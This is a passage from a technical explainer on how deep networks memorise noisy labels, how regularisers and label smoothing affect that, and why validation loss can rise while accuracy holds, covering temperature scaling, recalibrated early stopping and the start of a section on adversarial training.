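| Random crops and weight decay | 89.05 | 81.22 | not run |
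| Random crops | 89.31 | 79.66 | not run |
| Weight decay | 86.03 | 77.36 | 53.35 |
| None | 85.75 | 76.07 | 52.39 |
| None, random labels | 9.78 | 9.86 | 10.48 |

Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in all these runs. Weight decay changed test accuracy by less than two points, and in one case lowered it. The fully connected network's test accuracy was more than 30 points below that of the small Inception network.

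Regularisers mattered more on ImageNet, where only Inception V3 was trained:

| Labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| True | Augmentation | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| True | Weight decay | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| True | None | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Random | Dropout, weight decay | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| Random | Weight decay | 87.81 | 0.12 |
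| Random | None | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Removing augmentation, weight decay and dropout together lowered test accuracy by 18 points, and augmentation alone recovered 13 of them. More surprisingly, with both weight decay and dropout on, the network still memorised more than 90% of a million random labels, which was more than it memorised with weight decay alone. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the fully connected networks also fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay on, but AlexNet failed to converge.

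### What the random labels rule out

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". Networks still generalise well without it and can still fit noise with it.

They also make a more general argument about capacity. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, measures how well the best member of a family of models can match random labels of +1 and −1, averaged over many draws. It is close to 0 for a rigid family and 1 for a family that can match any labels. Classical theory bounds the generalisation gap by a multiple of this number, so if the family can match any labels, the bound is too loose to rule out any gap. The same network, trained in the same way, has a small gap with true labels and the largest possible gap with random ones, so no quantity that ignores the labels can explain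 the difference.

A network need not be unusual to fit any set of labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can represent any labelling of *n* examples with *d* inputs each. For 50,000 images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in their small Inception network.

The experiment shows that networks could memorise real data in the same way, not that they do. It also leaves open explanations of generalisation that depend on which solution training finds. In linear models, gradient descent from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest norm that fits the data. The same holds for kernel methods, which are linear in a much larger set of features and predict from a new image's similarity to each training image. With such a method, Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST training labels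 exactly, without regularisation or preprocessing, and got a test error of only 1.2%. But a small norm does not fully explain generalisation, because preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6% while raising the norm from about 220 to 390.

The experiments mostly compared a regulariser at its usual strength with no regulariser, so they cannot show whether a stronger setting would stop memorisation before it hurt the learning of real patterns.

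### Shared patterns come first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether networks learn real data the same way they learn noise. They trained a fully connected network for one epoch, 100 times, with different starting weights and data orders. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. With random inputs, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. If a network stored examples one by one, no example should be consistently easier than another, so the real data must contain patterns that some examples fit better.

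Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy got high, then declined as the network fit the wrong labels. To measure how intricate the decision boundaries were, they counted the validation images whose predicted class changed under a tiny, deliberately chosen alteration of the pixels. This count rose steeply while the network was fitting the wrong labels.

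Networks fit correct labels before wrong ones because of how gradients add up. Suppose CIFAR-10 has 5,000 cat photos and 20% of all labels are redrawn at random from the ten classes. About 4,100 cats keep the label "cat", and about 100 get each of the other nine labels. A feature that all cats share then receives 4,100 pushes towards "cat" and only 100 towards "dog". The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes how inconsistent gradients from noisy examples partly cancel, while those from shared patterns align. To fit a cat labelled "dog", the network has to use features that few other photos have, and those receive far smaller gradients. Infinite Faculty describes the same effect in deep linear networks, where memorising spreads the signal over many separate directions, each of which the network learns slowly.

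### Which regularisers slow the fitting of noise

To test regularisers, Arpit and colleagues trained a small AlexNet-style convolutional network on CIFAR-10 twice for each setting, once with true labels and once with entirely random ones. They varied the dropout rate on the input or hidden units from 0 to 0.9, weight decay from 0 to 1, and the strength of Gaussian noise on the input or hidden units. They also combined dropout with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered slightly to change the network's answer. For each method they plotted training accuracy on random labels against the best validation accuracy on real data. A flat curve means that the method can reduce memorisation without lowering validation accuracy on real data.

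Dropout combined with adversarial training worked best, and dropout was the most effective single method. Arpit and colleagues did not rank the other methods or test label smoothing. The ranking rests on one small network and one data set with entirely random labels. It also concerns speed, since dropout slowed the fitting of noise within a fixed amount of training. That is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a large network with dropout still fits the noise eventually.

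### Accuracy on the mislabelled examples

Real data sets usually have some wrong labels. Overall training accuracy reflects both learning and memorisation, but measuring how often the network reproduces the wrong labels separates the two. Suppose a network classifies 90% of new photos correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine other classes. If it had never trained on a cat photo randomly mislabelled as a dog, it would answer "dog" about 1% of the time. If the trained network gives 60% of the mislabelled photos their wrong labels, nearly all of that 60% is memorisation. This result approximates the average memorisation score of those examples without retraining the network with them left out.

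Researchers can also score the same photos against their true labels, which shows how often the shared patterns lead the network to the true label even though it trained on a wrong one. Neither score works well for natural errors, because a network can learn the same pattern that leads an annotator to mislabel huskies as wolves. The scores also don't detect memorisation of correctly labelled examples. A later section explains why memorising such examples may be useful when they are rare.

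### Label smoothing under label noise

Label smoothing looks like a poor remedy for wrong labels, since mixing the target with a uniform distribution amounts to adding more random errors. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, found that it helped all the same. They randomised 20% of the training labels and trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of smoothing. The accuracies on parts of the training set, in per cent, were:

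| Smoothing | Mislabelled examples, scored against the wrong labels | Mislabelled examples, scored against the true labels | Correctly labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.88 | 39.92 | 86.75 |
| 0.1 | 12.27 | 48.58 | 87.99 |
| 0.2 | 8.32 | 53.01 | 88.27 |

Label smoothing of 0.2 more than halved the memorisation of wrong labels without hurting the fit to correct ones. With smoothing of 0.1, one network's accuracy on clean test data rose from 57.1% to 60.7%. A ResNet-56 improved from 54.9% to 59.0%. Both networks gained at least three points on CIFAR-10, but the best gain on ImageNet was only 0.7 points.

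The previous section showed that smoothing hardly weakens the pull of a wrong label that the network has not yet fitted, so the halving is larger than that result would suggest. One possible reason is that this network was far from memorising every label. Without smoothing, it gave 42% of the mislabelled examples neither their true label nor their wrong one, and a modest change in the loss could alter its predictions for many of them. Lukasik and colleagues suggest weight shrinkage as the explanation. In a linear model with squared loss and centred data, smoothing by *ε* multiplies the best weights by 1 − *ε*, much as an L2 penalty would shrink them. They leave the formal link for deep networks open.

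Smoothing can also be too much of a good thing. Consider two classes whose labels flip with probability *e*. Averaged over many similar examples, the target for the true class becomes 1 − *e*, which is what label smoothing at rate 2*e* would have produced. The noise has already smoothed the labels. If *r** is the best smoothing rate for clean data, the rate *r* to apply to the noisy labels satisfies

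(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*) = 1 − *r**, so *r* = (*r** − 2*e*)/(1 − 2*e*)

With *r*\* = 0.1, the best smoothing rate is zero at 5% noise and −0.5 at 20% noise. A negative rate gives the labelled class a target above 1 and the other class a target below 0. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) derived this rule in *To Smooth or Not?* and found on several benchmarks that the best rate moved from positive to negative as noise increased.

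According to the formula alone, smoothing should not have helped in Lukasik and colleagues' experiment unless the best rate for clean data was already high. But the formula describes an average over unlimited data, where there are no individual labels to memorise. On a finite training set, smoothing also limits the network's confidence in particular wrong labels, and at moderate noise that benefit seems to outweigh the effect the formula describes. Wei and colleagues report that the best approach in practice was to start with ordinary cross-entropy, while the network learns the clean examples, and switch to negative smoothing later.

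### Ordinary and spectral weight decay

The evidence that ordinary weight decay protects against wrong labels is weak. Tallec, Yvinec and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Over-fitting with Quantization for Learning Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. Neither weight decay nor early stopping gave a significant benefit, while dropout helped when many labels were random. In the main comparison they used one standard setting per method, and they added the L2 penalty to the loss under Adam, a combination that regularises weights unevenly. On a set of face images with naturally unreliable labels, dropout raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 60.3 to 61.4. Weight decay reached 60.4 and label smoothing 59.8.

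*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, October 2026) proposes a form of decay that does better than ordinary decay. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output. The strength of a component is its singular value. Ordinary decay shrinks every singular value by the same percentage, while the new method subtracts the same amount from each. With a subtraction of 0.01, a component of strength 5 loses 0.2% and one of strength 0.05 loses 20%. The matrix ends up with fewer components that matter, which should leave the network less room to memorise details of single examples.

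They trained a fully connected network with 15 million weights and a recurrent network (GRU) on 3,000 MNIST digits for 60 epochs, and fine-tuned the language model BERT for 25 epochs on four text classification tasks. They always used the final checkpoint, on the grounds that practitioners often have no clean validation set for early stopping. At 60% random labels, the accuracies on clean test data, averaged over five draws of the wrong labels, were:

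| Task | No decay | Ordinary (L2) penalty | Spectral decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 45.71 | 45.78 | 63.56 |
| MNIST, GRU | 51.65 | 51.20 | 65.60 |
| BERT, AG News | 44.05 | 78.40 | 81.07 |
| BERT, DBpedia | 73.74 | 96.65 | 97.88 |
| BERT, Yahoo Answers | 40.95 | 61.34 | 65.93 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 29.76 | 38.62 | 42.78 |

On MNIST, ordinary decay had no measurable effect, and spectral decay beat it by 17.78 points. This advantage depended on the noise level. At 10% noise, the fully connected network scored 87.99% with or without spectral decay, which suggests that tuning had chosen a negligible decay strength.

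For BERT, where the lead was at most 4.59 points, the L2 column shows a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the distance from zero. This lets the network keep what it learned about language and penalises only the changes made for the new task, and it accounts for most of the improvement. On AG News it added 34 points, and a spectral penalty on the same distance added fewer than three more.

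Andriianov and colleagues chose the decay strengths in separate runs by accuracy on clean validation data, and on MNIST they did this for each noise level. But this step requires clean labels, which could also be used for early stopping.

### What survives inside a network that memorised wrong labels

A network that has memorised wrong labels and now does badly on new data may have lost the true classes, or it may still separate them internally. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that much of the information survives. They trained networks without dropout or early stopping on partly random labels, usually until they fitted the training set almost perfectly. Then they froze the weights and built a simple classifier on the activations of one layer at a time:

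1. Group the training examples by their labels, wrong ones included.
2. For each group, find the subspace that captures 99% of the variation in the layer's activations.
3. Assign a new example to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with its activations.

When 80% of MNIST labels were redrawn at random, a fully connected network scored 34% on the test set, while a classifier on the activations of its later layers scored over 80%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photos, the network scored 25% and the classifier about 75%. At noise levels between 20% and 80%, the classifier on the best layer beat the network in every case except a ResNet-18 at 20%. Ketha and Ramaswamy picked that layer by its test accuracy, which biases the result slightly upward. Several standard classifiers on the same activations did about as well.

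The probe had no access to the true labels, but it works because grouping images by their given label averages out the errors. When 80% of MNIST labels are redrawn, about 28% of the images labelled "3" really are threes, while each other digit makes up only about 8%. The correct digit is still the most common in each group, and the activations preserve that. Memorisation seems to happen largely in how the final layers read out the features. For the MNIST network, the probe was roughly as accurate as the network would have been with early stopping.

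Ketha and Ramaswamy also built the subspaces from the true labels, and reached 95% accuracy on MNIST with a network trained entirely on random labels. A kernel method applied directly to the pixels gets only 1.2% of test digits wrong, as described above, so this result mainly shows that training on random labels did not destroy the information in the images. On CIFAR-100 the same procedure reached only 4%, against 1% by chance.

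The aim of this approach is to find the true classes behind wrong labels. Becker and colleagues instead test how well an added output layer can recover random labels, including in a vision transformer with 10% wrong labels. A later section describes these experiments.

### When fitting noise does little harm

In benign overfitting, a model fits noise in its training data with little increase in test error. Infinite Faculty notes that researchers have demonstrated this in theory and in experiments, for linear and nonlinear models. A small linear example shows when to expect it.

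Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples labelled +1 or −1, with 20% of the labels flipped. One strong input equals the true class, and 100,000 weak inputs are each +0.01 or −0.01 at random, unrelated to the class. Many settings of the weights fit all 1,000 labels exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the one with the smallest norm.

- The weak inputs of one example form a vector with squared length 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. Two such vectors are almost perpendicular, so each example has what amounts to a private input.
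- The strong input gets a weight of about 0.59. That is the average agreement between label and class, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, shrunk slightly by the preference for small weights. The private inputs store whatever remains of each label.
- On a new example, the strong input contributes +0.59 or −0.59. The stored remainders add up to random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

The model therefore reproduces all 200 wrong labels and still classifies new examples correctly almost every time. This works when a few strong directions carry the signal and the weak ones far outnumber the examples without being large in total. With only 2,000 weak inputs of the same total size, the private vectors overlap, the noise grows to about 0.8, and the model gets about 23% of new examples wrong. With 100,000 weak inputs that are too large in total, the model stores even the signal in private inputs, the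 strong weight shrinks to 0.05, and more than a quarter of its predictions are wrong.

One result of Arpit and colleagues suggests a similar effect in deep networks, although these are not linear models. When they replaced some MNIST images with noise, reaching the best validation accuracy took a larger network than it did with clean data. They suggested that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without interfering with the real patterns.

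The heavy label noise in the experiments above reduced test accuracy. Without weight decay, the fully connected network of Andriianov and colleagues scored 88%, 80%, 65% and 46% on clean test digits when 10%, 25%, 40% and 60% of the training labels were random. If a random label can match the true class by chance, then 91%, 77.5%, 64% and 46% of the training labels were still correct. A nearest-neighbour classifier would score about the same.

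## When validation loss rises and accuracy does not fall

In 2017, researchers trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs and tracked its test loss and test error. Both dropped sharply at epoch 250, when the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth. Over the remaining epochs the loss rose again, but the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest loss would therefore have given up about two percentage points of accuracy, even though the standard reading of the loss curve is that the network overfitted from soon after epoch 250.

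The network chose the right class more often, but the probabilities it attached to its choices became less trustworthy. Cross-entropy mixes the two.

### How confident mistakes drive the loss up

Because cross-entropy has a floor of 0 but no ceiling, extra confidence gains little on right answers and costs a lot on wrong ones.

Suppose a network sorts 100 validation photos into two classes. At epoch A it gets 80 right and gives its chosen class a probability of 0.80 for every photo. At epoch B it gets 82 right, but the probability is 0.99 for every photo. The last column of the table shows epoch B after dividing the logits by 3.03.

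| | Epoch A | Epoch B | Epoch B, logits divided by 3.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 80 | 82 | 82 |
| Probability of the chosen class | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Loss on each correct answer | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Loss on each mistake | 1.61 | 4.61 | 1.71 |
| Average loss | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

Epoch B is the better classifier but has the higher loss, and its 18 mistakes account for 0.83 of its loss of 0.84. Raising confidence from 0.80 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.21 on each correct answer and raises it by 3.00 on each mistake, so it lowers the average loss only if the network is right more than about 93% of the time. The network is right on 82% of the validation photos, but late in training it is right on nearly all of its training photos, so gradient descent keeps raising its confidence.

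Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, attribute this pattern to the growth of the logits, which D'Angelo and colleagues also describe. Scaling up the logits keeps lowering the loss on examples that the network has already fitted. If one of those examples has a wrong label, the scaling also raises the loss on similar test examples, because the network becomes more certain of the wrong class. The test error stays the same because multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant doesn't change which one is largest.

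### Temperature scaling

The correction in the last column of the table is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by one number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax:

probabilities = softmax(*z*/*T*)

A temperature *T* above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. After training, developers freeze the network's weights and choose the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. Changing *T* does not change the order of the logits, so accuracy stays the same.

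At the best temperature, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the network's own probabilities. In the two-class example, suppose the rejected class has a logit of 0 and the predicted class has a logit of *m*. The true class then has an average logit of 0.82*m*, and the expected logit is *pm*, where *p* is the probability of the predicted class after scaling, so the best *p* is 0.82. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a logit of ln 99 = 4.60, and 0.82 to ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52, so the best temperature is their ratio, 3.03.

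In the example, one number removes the whole problem because every prediction is overconfident by the same amount. Real networks are less uniform, but one number still works surprisingly well. The 2017 experiments measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence (15 in this case) and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. For a standard 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut this error from 16.5% to 1.3% and the test loss from 1.50 to 1.04, while the test error stayed at 27.8%. A five-layer network of a much older design had an expected calibration error of only 4.9% before any correction, but it misclassified 45% of the test images.

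More flexible corrections can make calibration and accuracy worse. Matrix scaling replaces *T* with a full linear map of the logits. For 100 classes, this map has 10,100 adjustable numbers, fitted here on 5,000 validation images. It overfitted those images, raising the ResNet's expected calibration error to 25.5% and its test error to 38.8%.

The best temperature also shows how a network's overconfidence changes during training. In the 2017 work it rose throughout training on CIFAR-100, and Ranjan and colleagues saw the same on CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels, which means the networks grew steadily more overconfident.

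### Calibration error and refinement error

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a decomposition that makes the distinction exact. Let *p* be the probabilities that a network gives for some input, and let *c* be the actual class frequencies among all inputs that get the same *p*. The expected cross-entropy is then the average of

Σ_*k* *c_k* log(*c_k*/*p_k*) − Σ_*k* *c_k* log *c_k*

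The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies. The second sum, including its minus sign, is the refinement error, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the prediction is known. In the example, the calibration error rises from 0 at epoch A to 0.37 at epoch B, while the refinement error falls from 0.50 to 0.47. The loss rises because the calibration error increases by more than the refinement error decreases.

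A well-calibrated model can still predict poorly. On a problem with two equally common classes, a model that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its refinement error is 0.69, the worst possible.

Refinement error also reflects how well a network separates easy photos from hard ones, which accuracy does not measure. Suppose another network also gets 82 of the 100 photos right, but it gives its predictions a probability of 0.98 on 50 photos, of which it gets 49 right, and 0.66 on the other 50, of which it gets 33 right. This network is calibrated, and its refinement error is 0.37 instead of 0.47.

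Refinement error and calibration error are hard to estimate directly, because a network rarely gives exactly the same probabilities twice and sorting predictions into bins becomes impractical with many classes. Berta and colleagues proved that the refinement error equals the lowest expected loss that any function of the network's predictions could reach, and that the calibration error is the amount by which that function lowers the loss. Searching over all functions would overfit a finite validation set, so they search only over temperatures and use the loss after temperature scaling as their estimate of refinement error. This estimate tends to be too high, because a single temperature cannot correct every kind of miscalibration.

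### Why the two errors reach their minimum at different epochs

Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Neither error was at its minimum when the validation loss was lowest, and the refinement error reached its minimum later. They ran this illustration without weight decay to make the effect larger.

Their explanation is that as the network learns to separate the training classes almost perfectly, its predictions must become very confident to match its accuracy on the training set. New data are harder, so the same confidence is too high for them. The features may still be getting better at telling classes apart, in which case refinement error keeps falling while calibration error grows.

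In a simple model, calibration error and refinement error need not move together. Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance, and a linear classifier computes its logit as a weighted sum of the inputs. The classifier's expertise and confidence then determine both errors. Expertise depends on how well the direction of the weights matches that of the best possible classifier. Confidence is the length of the weight vector, measured using the covariance. The refinement error and the error rate depend only on expertise, and the calibration error is zero when confidence equals expertise. A classifier with an expertise of 2 gets about 16% of examples wrong at any confidence. If its confidence is 6, dividing the logits by 3 removes the calibration error without changing the refinement error.

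Berta and colleagues then controlled the fit with an L2 penalty, using 2,000 examples, 1,000 inputs and a best possible error rate of 10%. Weakening the penalty stands in for training longer. The penalty that minimised the loss was not the best for either component of the loss. Choosing the penalty that minimises refinement error and rescaling afterwards lowers the loss by about 2% in this case, and by up to 25% in other settings of the same model.

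Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. When most inputs are about equally informative, as in image classification, calibration error does. When a few informative inputs are mixed with many uninformative ones, refinement error does. Berta and colleagues suggest that some genomics problems may be like this. In these cases the usual advice reverses, and the raw loss can keep falling after the classifier has started to get worse.

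### Stopping on the loss after recalibration

The practical method changes only one step of ordinary early stopping:

1. After each epoch, compute the logits on the validation set.
2. Find the temperature that minimises the validation loss.
3. Record the loss at that temperature, not the raw loss.
4. At the end, keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded value, together with its temperature.

Fitting the temperature takes little compute. The loss is a convex function of 1/*T*, so halving the search interval 30 times is enough to find the minimum. Fitting the temperature and measuring the loss on the same validation examples could in principle make the loss look too low, but a version that separated the two by cross-validation did no better.

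To test the method on images, Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, which has more channels per layer, for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used weight decay and strong data augmentation, held back 10% of the training set for validation and repeated every run ten times. They applied temperature scaling to the checkpoints chosen by every stopping rule, so the table compares only the rules. Each cell gives the test loss and then the test accuracy in per cent.

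| Network and data | Stop on raw loss | Stop on accuracy | Stop on rescaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 / 94.6 | 0.155 / 95.1 | 0.154 / 95.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 / 73.2 | 1.001 / 73.1 | 0.983 / 73.0 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 / 96.9 | 0.124 / 96.9 | 0.119 / 97.0 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 / 95.9 | 0.122 / 96.4 | 0.120 / 96.3 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 / 78.4 | 0.791 / 78.6 | 0.771 / 78.5 |
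| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 / 97.3 | 0.112 / 97.3 | 0.109 / 97.3 |

On CIFAR-10, stopping on the raw loss lowered accuracy by about half a point. On CIFAR-100, accuracy hardly differed, but the rescaled loss picked checkpoints with about 3% lower test loss, so the gain came from better predicted probabilities rather than more correct answers. On SVHN, the stopping criterion barely mattered, except that stopping on accuracy gave the highest loss with both networks. Those differences are within run-to-run variation.

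Accuracy is a crude signal for choosing an epoch, because with 5,000 validation images, classifying ten more or ten fewer correctly moves it by 0.2 percentage points. The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, takes less compute than refitting the temperature and is less sensitive than cross-entropy to a few very confident mistakes. Stopping on the Brier score matched stopping on the rescaled loss for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but gave no improvement on CIFAR-100, where the test loss was 1.014.

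In the tabular experiments, Berta and colleagues used 196 classification data sets of between 1,000 and 100,000 rows to compare a plain fully connected network, a more elaborate one called RealMLP, and XGBoost, which builds a long sequence of small decision trees. For each model they tried 30 random settings and used the validation set to choose both the setting and the epoch. On most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 rows, choosing by rescaled loss gave a lower test loss than choosing by raw loss. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor test loss even after temperature scaling. Choosing by rescaled loss sometimes gave better test accuracy than choosing by validation accuracy, presumably because the rescaled loss is less noisy.

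On average, the raw loss reached its minimum first, the rescaled loss did so later, and accuracy peaked late. The same order appeared for the decision trees, so it is not specific to neural networks.

The advantage appeared only on data sets of about 10,000 rows or more, a size that leaves 1,600 rows for validation. On smaller data sets the results were noisy in both directions. Berta and colleagues note as a limitation that the rescaled loss can itself overfit a small validation set.

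### How wrong labels change the picture

The 2017 ResNet was trained on ordinary labels. With wrong labels, the gap between loss and accuracy can become extreme, and past some point accuracy suffers too. Ranjan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled by hand, so the errors were human confusions, not random ones. The validation and test sets had the same kind of errors. The table shows which epoch had the best validation score, averaged over eight runs.

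| Training labels | Wrong labels | Epoch with the lowest loss | Epoch with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0% | 90 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three annotators | 9% | 10 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong annotation wherever one exists | 40% | 8 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 0% | 93 | 88 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 40% | 7 | 91 |

With the original labels, test loss and test error are lowest at about the same epoch. With 9% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, their minimums are more than 80 epochs apart. With 40% wrong labels, the minimums are close together again because the error also gets worse early. It had risen from 46.8% to 49.7% by about epoch 24, which temperature scaling cannot fix.

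Miscalibration does not fully explain the middle cases either. With 9% wrong labels, test error was 22.2% at epoch 58, three percentage points higher than near epoch 94, so accuracy fell for a while and then recovered. A later section covers such recoveries.

A second data set gives a cleaner example. The task is to classify the land use shown in a satellite image into one of 62 categories, and the image alone is often not enough to identify the right one. The validation loss was lowest after two epochs, and by epoch 50 the test loss had risen from 1.58 to 2.83. The test error near the end of training was 43.2%, the same as at the epoch with the best validation error.

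Temperature scaling brought the loss curves back into line with the error curves across these experiments. In some cases the rescaled loss, now following the error, showed a rise and second fall that the raw loss had hidden. Ranjan and colleagues report the largest improvements from combining temperature scaling with averaging the weights over epochs or averaging the predictions of eight networks, so recalibration alone does not account for them.

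### Language models and multiple-choice tests

Large language models that see each text about once are usually close to calibrated, according to Berta and colleagues. The mismatch returns when developers train on the same text for several epochs, as they do in fine-tuning. Language modelling also resembles classification with noisy labels, since many words can reasonably follow the same beginning.

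In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed an ordinary, non-diffusion language model with a billion parameters through 64 epochs of pretraining on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The validation loss fell and then rose, as in textbook overfitting, but accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks kept rising.

Loss can rise without accuracy falling because accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark depends only on the differences in loss between the possible answers. The evaluator computes the cross-entropy of each answer given the question, and counts the model as correct if the right answer has the lowest value. Suppose the correct ending of a story has a loss of 2.0 per token early in training and the wrong endings average 2.3. Many epochs later the figures are 2.6 and 3.2. The loss on the correct ending has risen by 0.6, but the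 gap between it and the wrong endings has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6.

Ni and colleagues found that the correct options already had clearly lower loss than the wrong ones at the first checkpoint, after 3,600 training steps. Once the validation loss began to rise, the loss rose on both correct and wrong options, but the gap between them kept widening. This happened whether the validation text came from the same collection as the training text or from another one.

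They suggest that repeated exposure makes the model far too confident about certain stretches of text, which raises the loss wherever the model is wrong, while its ability to tell good continuations from bad ones keeps improving. That fits the account given above for classifiers. But they did not split the loss into calibration and refinement error, so it is unclear how much of the rise temperature scaling would remove. Unlike in a classifier, temperature scaling can also change which answer scores highest, because an answer's score is the sum of log-probabilities from a separate softmax for each token.

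Validation loss can also be misleading when comparing models. Ni and colleagues trained models on low-, medium- and high-quality text. The model trained on medium-quality text had the lowest validation loss, but benchmark scores improved with text quality.

Validation loss can also rise before performance falls on tasks where the model writes its own text, such as code generation. Researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion unique tokens of Python for about 150 epochs. Its validation loss began rising early, but its scores on coding benchmarks typically declined only later. The researchers hypothesise that many tokens, such as the wording of a comment, hardly affect whether a program works, so misplaced confidence in predicting them does little damage. They did not measure which tokens accounted for the excess loss.

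Benchmark scores do eventually fall. With half a billion unique tokens repeated 192 times, they declined well after the validation loss had started to rise. When Ni and colleagues trained ordinary models on a billion tokens for 96 epochs, those with eight billion parameters scored lower on the benchmarks than those with one billion. In these cases the rising loss was an early warning, but a poor guide to when benchmark performance would start to suffer.

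There is less evidence from fine-tuning that the lowest loss comes too early. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B for six epochs on about 8,850 chat examples. Between epochs 1 and 2, test loss rose for the ordinary checkpoints but fell for checkpoints with averaged weights and a fitted temperature. Choosing the epoch by this corrected loss gave 47.03% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, against 46.64% for the uncorrected model. The 0.4-point gain includes the effect of weight averaging.

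### When a rising loss is a real fault

Whether miscalibration matters depends on how the probabilities are used. If a photo application only displays the most likely label, epoch B from the worked example is better than epoch A. But suppose a clinic's software sends any case with a confidence below 95% to a doctor. At epoch A it sends all 100 cases. At epoch B it sends none, and 18 wrong answers go out unchecked. Here the rise in loss from 0.50 to 0.84 reflects a dangerous change, although accuracy improved. Temperature scaling lowers the confidence to 0.82, so the doctor sees every case again. But the fitted temperature is only valid for data like the validation set, so if next year's patients differ from last year's, the probabilities may be wrong again even though the network has not changed.

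Probabilities also matter directly when a language model generates text by sampling, because it picks each token in proportion to its probability. Suppose three continuations should have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but overconfidence has multiplied the logits by three. The model then gives them 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, and its text is less varied than it should be. Sampling at a temperature of three, which divides the logits by three, restores the right probabilities if the overconfidence is the same everywhere. If it is concentrated in particular passages, as Ni and colleagues suspect, a temperature high enough to correct those passages makes the rest of the text too random.

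A rising validation loss can also mean that the network is getting worse at its task, and the rescaled loss helps to tell whether it is. If the raw loss rises while the rescaled loss falls, the classifier is still improving and needs only a new temperature. If both rise, the most likely explanation is that refinement error is growing, and the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint. Falling accuracy confirms this, but accuracy can hold steady while the network loses the ability to separate easy cases from hard ones. A rise in both losses is not conclusive, because overconfidence that varies between examples also raises the rescaled loss.

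The same caution applies to comparisons of regularisers. In the 2017 experiments, increasing weight decay in a 110-layer ResNet kept improving its calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. Label smoothing limits confidence by design. A comparison on raw validation loss therefore favours both methods for limiting confidence, which rescaling the outputs with one fitted number after training could also have done. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration but not after it. Comparing regularisers on the loss after rescaling removes most of this advantage, and the remaining difference more closely reflects what the networks have learned.

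## Averaging the last epochs: overfitting in adversarial training

An ordinary image classifier can keep its accuracy for hundreds of epochs while its validation loss rises. In adversarial training, accuracy usually falls too, often by several points. At each step of adversarial training, an attack looks for the small change to each image that most raises the loss under the current weights, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

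The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, each pixel can typically change by at most 8. PGD starts from a random change within that limit, moves every pixel by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss, cuts any change larger than 8 back to 8, and repeats these last two steps ten times. The robust error is the share of test images the network gets wrong after the attack, and the standard error is the share it gets wrong without one.

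### The last five epochs against the best one

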